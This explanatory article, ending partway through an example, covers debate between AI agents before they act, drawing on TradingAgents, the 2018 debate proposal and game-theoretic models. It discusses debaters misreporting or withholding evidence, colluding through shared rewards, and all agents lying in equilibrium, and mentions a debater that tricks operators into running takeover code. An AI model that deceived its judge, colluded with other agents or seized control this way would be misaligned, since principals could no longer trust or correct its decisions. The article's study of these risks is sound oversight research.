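# Debate between AI agents before they act: incentives, manipulation and conflicting goals

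## What debate before acting is

In a pre-action debate, AI agents exchange arguments to decide which action to take. An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that can take actions such as placing an order, issuing a refund or steering a robot. The debaters may be different models or several copies of one model. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf they decide.

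Some actions are hard to undo, and the principal rarely has time to read everything the agents have read. If one agent has overlooked something, another may point it out before the action does any damage. Debate takes computation and delays the action. It also makes the principal depend on arguments, which is a risk because an agent can win an argument without being right.

### One debate from start to finish

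In an invented example, a furniture maker lets agents run its purchasing. The proposed action is to move the timber contract to a cheaper supplier. The agent proposing it has the price lists, while a second agent has the delivery records, which show that the cheaper supplier shipped late four times last year. Each agent has private information, meaning facts that bear on the decision and that nobody else can see unless the agent shares them.

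The first agent argues that the switch would save nine per cent, and the second points to the late shipments. The first replies that three of the four late shipments happened during a single port strike, and the second replies that the new contract has no penalty for delay. A decision rule determines how the debate ends and what action follows. The purchasing manager might decide, the agents might take a majority vote, or the agent responsible for deliveries might have a veto. If the manager reads the transcript and approves the switch, an agent with access to the ordering system then signs the contract.

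If the debate ends without a decision, the old contract continues. This default action is easy to forget when setting up a debate, and it favours whichever agent prefers it. Here, the second agent can keep the old contract by preventing a decision, without having to win the debate. The manager also never saw the delivery records, only what the second agent wrote about them.

In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) found that most systems of language models end their discussions by majority vote, a judge or consensus, and that almost all also stop after a fixed number of rounds. A system with a round limit and a consensus rule needs a default action in case the agents reach the limit without agreeing.

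### Three forms

In a judged debate, agents argue opposing sides and a separate human or model decides. In a typical arrangement, used in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), each debater is given an answer to defend, reasons in private, and then writes an argument, which is the only part the judge reads. The same prompt also requires debaters to adopt valid points from the other side, so they have to defend their answer and seek the truth at the same time. Some systems called debate are much simpler. In a comparison system in *No Action Without a NOD* (2026), a model generates three candidate next steps for a customer-service agent, and a judge model picks one based on accuracy, compliance with policy and what the customer wants. The judge sees the conversation and the three options, but no arguments from rival agents.

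In a peer debate, the agents read one another's answers, revise their own, and decide by consensus or vote. *MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) uses this kind of debate to check instructions given to a household robot. Before the robot plans anything, several agents independently label the instruction safe or unsafe and give reasons. An instruction to microwave a metal bowl, for example, is unsafe, though a ceramic bowl would be fine. Another agent, the critic, scores each answer on its logic, the hazards it identifies, its grounding in objects that are actually present, and its clarity. The agents then see one another's answers and scores and answer again. The debate ends early if they all agree; otherwise, a majority vote decides after the last round. The critic doesn't vote, but its scores clearly influence the agents that do. The paper reports that the system, running on GPT-4, refused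 92% of unsafe instructions and carried out 73% of safe ones.

Bargaining is different because the agents serve different principals. When the furniture maker's agent haggles with the supplier's agent over price and delivery dates, there is no judge to pick the better argument. Either side can refuse, so the decision rule is agreement and the default action is no deal. A buyer with another supplier waiting can hold out longer than one without, however good the seller's arguments are. The worst terms each side would accept are also private information, which each has an obvious reason to conceal.

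Real systems mix the forms. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), three or four specialist agents, acting as peers, each proposed a share portfolio, criticised the others' proposals and revised their own. The system then either took the plain average of the final proposals or had a judge model merge them.

### A published example: TradingAgents

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known design for a debate before a trade, modelled on the departments of a trading firm. Four analyst agents first write reports on a company's accounts, the news, the mood on social media and the movements of the share price. Two researcher agents read these reports and debate the investment, with the bull assigned to argue for it and the bear against it. After a set number of rounds, a facilitator agent reviews the exchange, selects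 the prevailing view and records it. A trader agent turns that view into a trade. Three risk agents (risk-seeking, neutral and conservative) then discuss the trade, and a fund manager agent makes the final adjustments and approves it. One prediction takes eleven language model calls and more than twenty tool calls.

The exchange between the bull and bear researchers is a judged debate, because a facilitator picks the winner and neither researcher has to agree. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of such systems, instead classes it as debate-based consensus.

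Xiao and colleagues published the log of one decision, on Apple shares on 19 November 2024. The bull agent cited a gross margin of 46.21%, an upcoming AI device for the home and purchases by large investment firms. The bear agent cited the high share price relative to earnings, share sales by Apple's own executives, tension with China, and short-term debts larger than the assets available to pay them. Both had the same reports, so neither had private information. The risk agents then reviewed the same points, each with a different tolerance for loss, and the fund manager approved a purchase.

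The evidence that the debate improved the trades is weak. Xiao and colleagues reported a gain of 26.62% on Apple in a simulation on historical prices from January to March 2024, when simply holding the shares lost 5.23%. But the simulation covers only three months, and the paper compares the agents with simple trading rules, never with the same agents trading without debate. The annualised figure for Apple, 30.5%, also does not fit the paper's own formula, which would turn such a quarter into a yearly gain of well over 100%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a broader survey, reports that short test periods with rising markets are a known flaw of some studies in this field.

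Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, later tested the TradingAgents design with live prices and a simulated portfolio, running it on five language models in August and September 2025. On Tesla shares, the results ranged from a loss of 38.72% to a gain of 21.91%, while holding the shares gained 46.88%. On BioMarin, a drug company whose shares fell, four of the five versions did better than holding. Two months and a handful of assets are too few to settle the question, but the results do not support the original numbers. Neither do the results of Huang and colleagues, who tested a different system. Their debating agents beat an equal split across the available shares only 33% of the time.

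### Where the idea came from

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address the problem that people cannot directly judge the work of a system that knows more than they do. Two agents receive "a question or proposed action" and take turns making short statements, and a human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they said that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

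"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposes debate as a training method. The agents learn from the verdicts, which serve as their reward, and after training the system can answer or act without a debate. TradingAgents and MADRA instead assign roles to existing models through written instructions and run the debate when a decision is needed. This difference affects how much carries over from the 2018 paper, which relies on agents that have learned to win over many games. A model that has only been told to argue the bear's case has had no such training and faces no penalty for arguing badly.

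In the paper's one experiment, two agents revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, each trying to convince it of a different digit. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. This task was far from any real decision. Irving and colleagues left debates in ordinary language for later because the dialogue systems of the time were not good enough.

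Peer debate between language models followed in 2023. Both trading studies cite an early paper by Du and colleagues, *Improving factuality and reasoning in language models through multiagent debate*, as a reason to expect discussion between agents to help. Models have changed a great deal since both of these starting points, and today's systems have inherited mostly the layout.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about goals

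Irving and colleagues illustrate their game with the choice of a holiday destination. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. This disagreement is about facts, so looking up the passport office's processing times can settle it if both sides accept the result.

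Two people planning a trip together can agree on all the facts about passports, prices and weather and still want to go to different places, because one wants to lie on a warm beach and the other wants to see glaciers. This is a disagreement about goals, which full agreement on the facts may not resolve. The problem doesn't arise in the paper's example because there is only one traveller, who is also the judge.

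A useful test is whether the two sides would still disagree if both had seen all the evidence. Many disputes are partly about facts and partly about preferences. In the Apple log, the risk-seeking agent expected the share price to break upwards, and the conservative agent warned that it could just as well break downwards. Later prices would settle that question. But the conservative agent also granted that there was potential for high rewards and still preferred to protect the firm's assets. Market data can't settle how much loss is worth risking for a given gain, and that decision belongs to the principal.

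A decision rule has to handle disagreements about facts differently from disagreements about goals. A judge or a majority can be right or wrong about a fact, and later events may show which, whereas a verdict on goals puts one weighting of them ahead of another. Tillmann blurs this distinction by treating the agents' answers to test problems as preferences. He then concludes that no optimal decision procedure exists, based on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about the limits of combining rankings. But a test problem has a correct answer whatever the agents prefer, and Arrow's theorem is an obstacle when there is no such answer and the rankings are all there is to go on.

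### Misreporting and four terms from game theory

An agent misreports when it states false information, withholds or selects true information, or misstates its own preferences, in order to change the decision. An honest mistake does not count. In the timber case, the second agent could claim six late shipments when the records show four. If the first agent had seen those records, it could leave them out, or mention only the months in which everything arrived on time, without writing anything false. In the haggling with the supplier, the buyer's agent could insist that it needs delivery by March when May would do. Exaggeration can be a false statement or a misstated preference, depending on whether the agent inflates a fact or a need.

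Selective use of evidence is a particular risk in a judged debate, because each side is supposed to present its own case and leave the opponent to supply whatever is missing. The opponent may not do so, as happened in the Apple log. The bull praised five years of revenue growth. The bear cited negative signals from insiders' share dealings throughout the year, although the analysts' report noted a sharp turn to the positive in September. Neither mentioned that, according to the same report, quarterly earnings per share had fallen 34% on a year earlier. The fall may have had an innocent explanation, such as a one-off charge, but nobody discussed it. The fund manager then approved the purchase, citing Apple's "consistent earnings growth".

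Whether an agent can gain by misreporting depends on the game it is in. A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. A judged debate with a single winner is zero-sum, and designers choose it hoping to give each agent a reason to expose the other's lies. Bargaining is usually not zero-sum, because both parties can gain from a deal.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the holiday example, if the judge can reliably rank any two destinations, the first agent does best to open with the best one, because the second agent could beat any other choice by naming the best. An equilibrium can be honest, as this one is, or dishonest. Suppose that agents for two departments compete for a budget, and the judge, expecting inflated requests, cuts every request by a fifth. An agent that asks for exactly what its department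 needs then gets too little, so both agents keep inflating their requests, and neither gains by being the only one to stop.

Cheap talk is a message that an agent can send without giving anything up and that nobody can check. Verifiable evidence is evidence that an agent can withhold but cannot fake. Irving and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin toss. Two agents cannot usefully debate whether the coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it. The claim "It was heads" is cheap talk, and the coin itself is verifiable evidence. In the timber case, a promise that the supplier is reliable is cheap talk, while a delivery record that the judge can pull straight from the warehouse system comes close to being verifiable. An agent cannot invent verifiable evidence, but it can still choose what to reveal. Other agents cannot directly inspect its preferences, so most of what it says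 about them remains cheap talk.

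## Choosing what the debaters are rewarded for

A principal cannot inspect an agent's preferences, but whoever trains the agent chooses what to reward. Training adjusts the agent to earn as much reward as it can, so this choice largely determines how the agent behaves in a debate. When a system only prompts a model, the model's behavior depends instead on how faithfully it follows an instruction such as "convince the judge".

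In the timber case, the furniture maker could reward an agent for winning the manager over to its side. An agent that maximises this reward makes whatever case the manager is most likely to accept. The furniture maker could instead wait a year and reward both agents according to how much money the chosen contract saved. Each agent would then steer the manager towards the contract with the largest first-year saving, and would mislead the manager if that helped. The furniture maker could also reward both agents for accuracy, whenever the manager made the decision that the facts supported. An agent that maximises accuracy shares everything useful, including the weak points of its own case. But somebody has to know the right decision before giving this reward.

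### Rewarding the winner

Irving and colleagues reward only the agent that wins, which makes the debate zero-sum. Suppose the first agent falsely claims that the cheaper supplier has never shipped late. The second agent can easily win by producing the delivery records. If the opponent can find the flaw in every lie and explain it to the judge, liars lose more often than they win. The best strategy for both agents is then to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

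This argument rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They tested it informally with people, who debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, and each debater could reveal a single pixel. Lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game. For example, a debater who passed off a cat's green eye as a blade of grass had to explain why there was no green above or below it. A sales forecast has far fewer details that could contradict a lie than a photograph does. The claim also fails if the refutation is too long or technical for the judge to follow, or if the judge already believes the lie and discounts evidence against it.

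In the original game, the agents choose their own answers and may both choose the same one. Irving and colleagues designed it this way so that no agent would be rewarded for fooling the judge. Many later systems assign the sides instead. An agent that has to defend a wrong answer can win only by misleading the judge, so assigning opposite sides and rewarding winning partly trains the agents to deceive.

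Even if honesty is the best strategy, agents may not learn it in training, or may not keep to it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, lists what debate training still needs: guarantees that the agents explore enough strategies during training, good human input, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can locate. Prover–estimator debate, a later training method, is aimed at obfuscated arguments.

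Rewarding only the win also encourages debaters to gamble. A Go player who is behind may start a large, messy fight, because a large loss counts the same as a small one. Similarly, a losing debater can make confusing or misleading claims in the hope that one works. Irving and colleagues suggest a graded score, in which one agent receives a number from −1 to 1 and the other receives its negative. An agent then has no reason to take a gamble that lowers its expected score, but the judge has to decide the margin of victory as well as the winner.

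According to *The "AI Debate" Debate*, a debater that cares only about winning has an incentive to trick the operator into running code that takes over and settles the debate in its favour. Irving and colleagues hope the opponent would win by pointing out the attempt. That works only if the opponent notices in time, and it would not prevent an attack that lets both agents win.

### When the truth wins: feature debate

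Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model to find out when debate leads to the truth. In their feature debate, the world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The debaters are asked for a quantity, also between 0 and 1, that depends on some of these features. Both debaters see the whole list. They commit to their answers and then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N.

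The debaters never lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and punish the lie. The judge knows how common different worlds are and updates correctly on each revealed feature, but doesn't consider why the debaters chose to reveal these features and not others. If the judge's final estimate is J and the debaters answered a and b, the first debater receives |J − b| − |J − a| and the second receives the negative of that. Each debater therefore wants its own answer to be close to J and its opponent's to be far from it.

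An agent that maximises this reward predicts which answer the judge will settle on and gives that answer. If the true answer depends on N features or fewer, either debater can reveal all the relevant features without the other's help, so the judge will reach the true answer and any other answer will lose.

This guarantee no longer holds if there is just one more relevant feature. Suppose that switching timber suppliers is safe only if the new supplier is solvent, has a working kiln and has enough lorries. All three are true, the judge initially gives each an even chance, and each debater can reveal two facts. The debater in favour of the switch reveals two of the three conditions, and the other debater reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge then estimates a 50% chance that the switch is safe, although it is certain to be. Both debaters can foresee this, so both answer "50%" from the start,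 and neither has a reason to give the true answer. If the judge initially considers each condition very unlikely, the estimate stays near zero until the last one is confirmed. Kovařík and Carey prove that the error can be as large as the scale allows.

In this example, one side needs more arguments than the other. Debate also goes wrong if each new fact reverses the answer. For instance, whether a lamp is on may depend on whether an odd or even number of people have pressed its switch. A judge who thinks each further press is unlikely will confidently reverse their answer every time a debater reveals one, so whoever speaks last wins.

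A debater can also stall. It might point out that the new supplier lost its safety certificate in May, which looks like a decisive objection until the opponent spends a turn showing that the supplier got it back in June. A debater with a bad case can keep raising such problems, if it has enough of them, until the opponent runs out of turns. Stalling is even easier when a problem takes several turns to explain away.

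To detect such failures, Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If the judge's final estimate changes when both debaters play as well as possible, at least one of the two estimates is wrong by at least half the change. The test would detect the failure in the lamp example but not in the three-conditions example, where the judge ends at 50% whoever speaks first. So a large effect of speaking order suggests a failure, but finding no effect is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Irving and colleagues similarly propose asking for the judge's opinion after each statement to see whether it is still swinging at the end.

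The model also includes easier cases, such as choosing a car, where the pros and cons are often roughly independent pieces of evidence whose weights add up. Each debater then presents its N strongest arguments, their order makes no difference, and the judge goes wrong only to the extent that one side has more left unsaid than the other. If one side has a single argument of weight 3 and the other has five of weight 1, a one-round debate favours the first side and a five-round debate favours the second. The judge can stop early once the trailing side's remaining arguments are too weak to change the result.

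In another easy case, each feature matters half as much as the one before, and each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. The error after N rounds is at most L/2^√N, with √N rounded down. Here L is an upper bound on the difference between any two possible answers. After sixteen rounds, the error is at most a sixteenth of L.

Real debaters rarely know everything, and judges cannot check every fact. But real debaters can make broad claims, such as "this supplier is reliable", and let the opponent attack the weakest point, which may take far fewer turns than revealing every fact. A designer can still use the model to compare how many facts a decision depends on with how many each debater has room to present. If a decision depends on eight facts and each debater has room for three, a reward for winning may favor the side with the shorter case.

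### Rewarding the outcome

In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Kovařík argues against rewarding debaters for good results or a productive discussion, even though the principal cares about results. He considers two changes that would probably improve a discussion between people: punishing both debaters if the debate is inconclusive, and rewarding both if they both propose good solutions. Either change gives the debaters something to gain or lose together, which a debater may put at risk by exposing its opponent.

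In his example, an agent notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the agent's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of winning if it keeps quiet, and a 55% chance if it points out the flaw and the judge is not confused. If a confused judge means a draw, worth half a win, then pointing out the flaw is worth 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, so the agent does it. If a confused judge means that both agents lose, pointing out the flaw is worth only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. The agent then does slightly better by keeping quiet, and the principal doesn't find out about the flaw.

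Agents that both want the same outcome have an even stronger reason to keep quiet. Suppose the furniture maker rewards both agents for the first year's savings, and both know that the cheaper contract includes a steep price rise in the second year. Neither gains by telling the manager. If they were competing to win the debate, the agent defending the old contract would mention the price rise. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honest behaviour but rejected the idea for a similar reason. The judge has no independent measure of honesty, so the agents could earn the reward by telling lies that agree with each other.

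Repeated debates add to the problem when the agents share some of the reward, because one can stay silent today in exchange for the other's silence tomorrow. In a strictly zero-sum game, remembering earlier debates does not change the best strategy.

A commenter on Kovařík's essay pointed out that a contest that looks zero-sum may also leave room for cooperation. If each agent's reward is the voltage in a wire inside its own machine, and the judge sends a pulse to the winner's wire, the agents could jointly persuade the judge to connect both wires to a power source. Agents with opposite goals may also cooperate if they disagree about the facts. In Kovařík's example, someone wants to eat what he thinks is chocolate, while his enemy thinks it is poison, so they work together to get him to eat it.

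### Copies of the same model

Kovařík assumed that the debaters are copies of each other, which removes most such disagreements about facts. Copies are also equally skilled, so neither can easily tell lies that the other is too weak to refute. Irving and colleagues suggested also letting each copy read the other's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs, which should make deliberate lies easy to discover.

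But discovering a lie is useful only if the copy has a reason to report it, which depends on what training has taught the model to want. If each copy wants to win, the two are opponents, however similar they are, but if both want a particular supplier to get the contract, they have no reason to expose each other. The two cases can look the same in training, since an agent with a favourite supplier may still debate well to earn its reward.

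One reply is to train the debaters separately, so that they are less likely to share a hidden goal, but the commenter on Kovařík's essay saw a danger in this too. Reward during training always coincides with several events, such as a finger near a button, the button moving and a current flowing, and separately trained agents may come to care about different ones. They could then find an outcome that both count as a win. On this view, it would be safer if both agents cared about the same event, each on its own side. The commenter and Kovařík both reason about hypothetical agents, and neither offers an experiment showing which problem is worse.

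Another reply is to reward an agent for exposing the other. In the simplest version, a second copy of the agent receives 1 and the first receives 0 if the second points out something that the judge accepts as a flaw. If the second finds nothing, the rewards are reversed. This favours the accuser, because some things only look like flaws, so the accused needs a chance to respond. Irving and colleagues also suggest that the judge punish misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. Kovařík and Carey mention a separate debate about whether one of the agents is arguing fairly, but they warn that it may be harder to judge than the first debate. All these rewards work only if the accuser prefers them to whatever it would gain by staying silent.

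### Two debaters tell the truth and three lie

Adding a debater can make a debate less honest, even though a conspiracy would then need more members. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, describes a game in which two debaters both tell the truth, but adding a third makes all of them lie.

There are two possible answers, one true and one false, and every agent knows which is which. The agents answer one after another, and each hears the earlier answers. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer. Otherwise they present evidence over many rounds, and the human chooses the answer with more evidence behind it. Agents can find evidence for either answer, but the evidence for the true one is slightly more convincing. So the answer with more supporters wins, and the true answer wins if there is a tie.

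The human then picks one supporter of the winning answer at random, and that agent receives a reward of 1. Each agent also slightly prefers the human to be wrong, so it loses a small amount c whenever the human is right. Backward induction solves such a game by starting with the last agent's choice and working back to the first.

Suppose there are two agents and the first has lied. If the second also lies, they share the reward and each expects 1/2. If the second tells the truth, the debate is a tie, which is decided in favor of the truth, and the second agent alone collects 1 − c, which is better than 1/2 as long as c is small. If the first agent has told the truth, the second would lose by lying, so it tells the truth too. The first agent can foresee that lying would leave it with nothing and that telling the truth would give it 1/2 − c, so both tell the truth.

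With three agents, ties are impossible. The third agent's expected rewards depend on what the first two have answered:

| First two answers | Third tells the truth | Third lies | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1/3 − c | −c | Truth |
| Both false | 0 | 1/3 | Lie |
| One of each | 1/2 − c | 1/2 | Lie |

The outcome of the game depends on the last row. When the first two agents disagree, the third picks the winner. It expects to share the reward with one other agent whichever it picks, so its slight preference for the human to be mistaken determines its choice.

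The second agent lies whatever the first one does. If the first told the truth, the second expects a reward of 1/2 from lying, because it knows the third will join it, and only 1/3 − c from telling the truth. If the first lied, the second does best to lie too, because telling the truth would leave it alone on the losing side. The first agent foresees that it would be outvoted if it told the truth, so it also lies, and all three give the human the same false answer.

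Sornwanee proves that the same pattern holds for any even or odd number of agents if c is small enough. He also proves that the pattern reverses when agents slightly prefer the human to be right but the truth is slightly harder to argue for. An odd number of agents then tell the truth, while an even number lie despite their preference, because each expects the false answer to win a tie. In both results, the persuasiveness of the truth decides the outcome when the number of agents is even, by breaking ties, and the agents' own small preference decides it when the number is odd.

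This result depends on the model's assumptions, so it doesn't show that designers should always use two debaters. The human in the model effectively counts supporters and doesn't discount evidence because an interested party selected it. Agents can always find evidence for a false answer, and they predict one another perfectly. The result also depends on the order of speaking. If the three agents had to answer simultaneously, three true answers would also be an equilibrium, because a lone liar would lose. The model still gives reason for caution about contests with more than two players. Although the rewards for being chosen always add up to 1, so the agents compete for a fixed prize, two of them can gain by joining forces against the one that tells the truth.

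### Agents whose biases cancel out

AI agents that care about the outcome can still give a user good advice if they compete and are biased in different directions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a user who consults several agents, each of which wants something different from what the user wants.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system prefers better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drug. Suppose that there are two companies and that each system values its own drug at 0.2 more than the drug is worth to the patient. For a patient who would do better on drug X, the values might be:

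| | Benefit to the patient | Value to X's agent | Value to Y's agent | Average of the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Drug Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Y's agent would prescribe the wrong drug. But the average of the two agents' values is 0.1 above the patient's benefit for both drugs, so it ranks them correctly. A utility function assigns such a value to every action in every state of the world, and the convex hull of the agents' utility functions, U₁ and U₂, is the set of all their weighted averages. The user's utility lies near this hull if, for some constant c and non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + c is close to the user's utility for every action and state. Neither the doctor nor the agents need to calculate the weights.

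The simplest of the theorems is about a doctor who tests both systems and then uses only the one that gives better results. Suppose that half the patients need X and half need Y, with the same benefits as in the table, and that the doctor currently uses a system that always recommends X. Y's agent gets an average value of 0.55. If Y's agent gave completely honest advice, the doctor would switch to it, half the patients would receive Y, and the agent's average value would rise to 0.7. Always recommending X is therefore not an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies whenever the doctor does worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser, because at least one agent would gain by giving the same advice as that adviser. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of this game the user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser.

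Two other theorems cover users who talk to all the agents before acting. Under the first, if a perfectly aligned agent could lead the user to the best action, she does equally well in every equilibrium with the misaligned agents. The second covers a user who honestly reports her current estimates throughout the conversation and sometimes makes mistakes when choosing. She does nearly as well as with an aligned agent if such an agent could have taught her roughly how good each action is.

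The condition is easy to break. Suppose there is also the option of prescribing no drug, worth 0.65 to this patient. Neither company gains from it, so both agents value it at 0.65, while their average for drug X is 0.7. Averaging now selects drug X, even though the patient would be better off without it. Changing the weights does not solve this, because both companies want to sell something. Competition removes only the biases that the agents do not share. In the timber case, agents working for two suppliers would expose each other's late deliveries, but neither would suggest buying less timber.

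If the choice is only between the two drugs, the companies cannot both gain by agreeing to give bad advice. Their agents' values for a drug always add up to twice the patient's benefit plus 0.2, so any deal that leaves patients worse off on average than honest advice would also leave at least one company worse off. But *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) points out that with a single misaligned agent, there is no competition to rely on. It also warns that broad claims about equilibria with several advisers are delicate.

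Collina and colleagues tested how easily the condition holds. A language model with a handwritten prompt played the user and rated 1,000 ethical scenarios, while up to 100 rephrasings of the prompt served as the misaligned agents. The best weighted average of the agents' ratings came much closer to the user's ratings than the best single agent did. This test is easy to pass because the rephrasings are all meant to produce the same ratings, and their errors can average out. The paper's comparison with opinion polls is a harder test because it uses answers from real people and various language models. Weighted averages of the models' answers again matched people better than any single model did across a wide range of questions. Neither test covers rival companies deliberately training their systems to influence a decision.

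### Rewarding accuracy

If both debaters were rewarded for a correct decision, neither would have a reason to hide anything. ColMAD, the protocol in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, is meant to come close to this. It instructs two models to look for evidence the other has missed, quote it exactly, name a possible weakness in their own argument and state how confident they are. In the theory behind the protocol, each agent's reward is the amount of information its message adds about the correct answer.

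The same paper claims that rewarding debaters for winning can, in the worst case, leave the judge deciding no better than without the debate. It treats the debaters' statements as cheap talk. If the judge ignores what the debaters say, they have no reason to say anything informative, and if they say nothing informative, the judge is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

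This result is weaker than it may seem because the paper calculates the risk of competitive debate from its worst equilibrium and that of collaborative debate from its best, so the ranking follows partly from the definitions. The paper also acknowledges that in earlier experiments, some competitive debates did inform the judge. Verifiable evidence is also not cheap talk, since a judge who can pull the delivery records has no reason to ignore a debater who says where to look.

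ColMAD was tested on detecting mistakes in answers written by GPT-4, such as a maths problem that did not meet its specifications. The F2 score combines the share of mistakes found with the share of reported mistakes that were real, and gives more weight to the share found. Over ten runs, ColMAD scored between 12 and 37 points higher than competitive debate on a scale of 100. When GPT-4o mini worked with Llama 3.1 70B, ColMAD beat the better of the two models working alone by 2.6 points with GPT-4o mini as the judge and by 2.1 points with Llama as the judge. With a weaker partner, Mistral Small, GPT-4o mini did about 1.5 points worse than on its own.

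So most of the large gain comes from avoiding the damage done by competitive debate. That damage was sometimes severe. In a single run with GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, the competitive version scored 25, while GPT-4o mini alone scored 82. However, the competitive version differed slightly from the debate Irving and colleagues proposed, because it assigned the debaters opposite sides. It also debated every item, whereas ColMAD skipped the debate if the two models agreed from the start. Letting the competitive version skip those debates too improved its results, but it still did worse than ColMAD for every pair of models.

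Every version in these experiments used prompts, and no model was trained with a reward. The results therefore show that telling models to cooperate works better than telling them to win, but not what either reward would produce after long training. Cooperation also didn't help copies of the same model. Two instances of GPT-4o mini using ColMAD averaged about 81, a point less than one instance alone. Any missing evidence they could offer each other was not enough to make up for the mistakes that the discussion introduced.

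Training debaters with a reward for accuracy requires knowing which answers are correct. Human annotators had already identified the mistakes in GPT-4's answers. A company can build a similar dataset from past decisions whose results are known and train the agents on it, hoping that they stay accurate on new decisions. But an agent that can tell new decisions from past ones might not stay accurate on the new ones.

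Using the judge's opinion as a stand-in for the truth rewards the debaters for persuasion again. This may be worse than a contest, because both agents then gain from making the judge confident, whether or not the judge is right. Kovařík and Carey mention a better measure, an exam on the subject that the judge takes before and after the debate, but someone who knows the answers still has to write it.

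Waiting for results avoids this problem but creates others. A good decision can turn out badly through bad luck, so the company needs many decisions before the rewards reliably reflect how well the agents argued. It also sees only the results of the options it chose. If the manager keeps the old timber contract, nobody finds out how the new supplier would have performed, and an agent that wrongly argued against the switch loses no reward. Agents trained this way may learn to favour the option that leaves no evidence of a mistake.

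The furniture maker could also pick one decision in twenty at random and pay someone to investigate it thoroughly, including the option the manager rejected. If the agents don't know in advance which decisions will be checked, they have a reason to be accurate in all of them. But they can still gain by hiding things that even a thorough investigation would miss.

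## Making claims checkable and setting the rule for winning

An agent has less to gain from lying if the principal can check its claims. The agent can still keep quiet about verifiable evidence, such as delivery records that the purchasing manager can open, but a careful manager can learn something from that silence.

### Evidence that agents can hide but not fake

Suppose a supplier made between zero and four late deliveries last year, and the manager considers each number equally likely. The supplier's agent can show the full record or nothing, and it wants the manager to expect as few late deliveries as possible. If agents never showed their records, the manager would expect two late deliveries, so an agent with zero or one would gain by showing its record. Once those agents do, a silent agent must have two, three or four, and the manager expects three. An agent with two then gains by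 showing its record as well. That leaves three or four for silent agents, and the manager expects 3.5, so an agent with three also shows its record. The manager can then assume that any silent agent has four.

Economists call this unravelling, and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) is one of the original sources of the argument. It works only if the manager knows that the agent has the record and which way the agent would like to mislead. Suppose half of all agents have no record to show, and the manager can't tell which ones. Agents with three or four late deliveries can now stay silent and pass for agents with no record. The manager expects (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.7, or about 2.4, late deliveries from a silent agent, which is fewer than these agents actually had.

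An AI agent can easily claim that it found no record. If the system, rather than the agent, logs every file the agent opens, the manager can check the claim.

The manager also has to know what to be suspicious about. *Strategic Argumentation*, a paper on persuasion without lying, describes a patient who doesn't know which factors matter in choosing a treatment and relies on a doctor who may profit from one of the options. If she has never heard of a factor, she can't infer anything from the doctor's silence about it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model costing less over its lifetime. A buyer who knows that fuel prices vary can ask which price the chart assumes, but a buyer who doesn't may just think the furnace is cheap.

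### Why a rival helps

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a judge may not need competition if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the parties' preferences. A judge who lacks this knowledge can't generally rely on competition to replace it, but competition can replace some or all of it if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

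Suppose the manager takes all evidence at face value and never wonders what is missing. The evidence presented so far favours the cheaper supplier, but the full evidence would favour the old contract. The agent that wants the old contract then gains by presenting all the evidence. The manager can't settle on a wrong decision as long as one agent prefers the right one, has the evidence for it and has room to present it.

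Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also help in this way if the judge is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, the judge needs both competition and scepticism, for example when both agents work for timber suppliers and neither will suggest buying less.

### When the judge can hear only two arguments

Debaters often lack room to present all the evidence. A judge who hears only part of it can decide wrongly even if everything they hear is true, as in the feature debates of Kovařík and Carey. Glazer and Rubinstein showed in *Debates and Decisions* (2001) that the rules for replying then affect how often the judge is right.

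In their example, five facts each favour one of two options, and the right option is the one most of them favour. For the timber contract, the facts might concern the new supplier's price, punctuality, quality, solvency and capacity. All 32 possible combinations are equally likely. Both agents know all five facts, but the manager has time to check only two.

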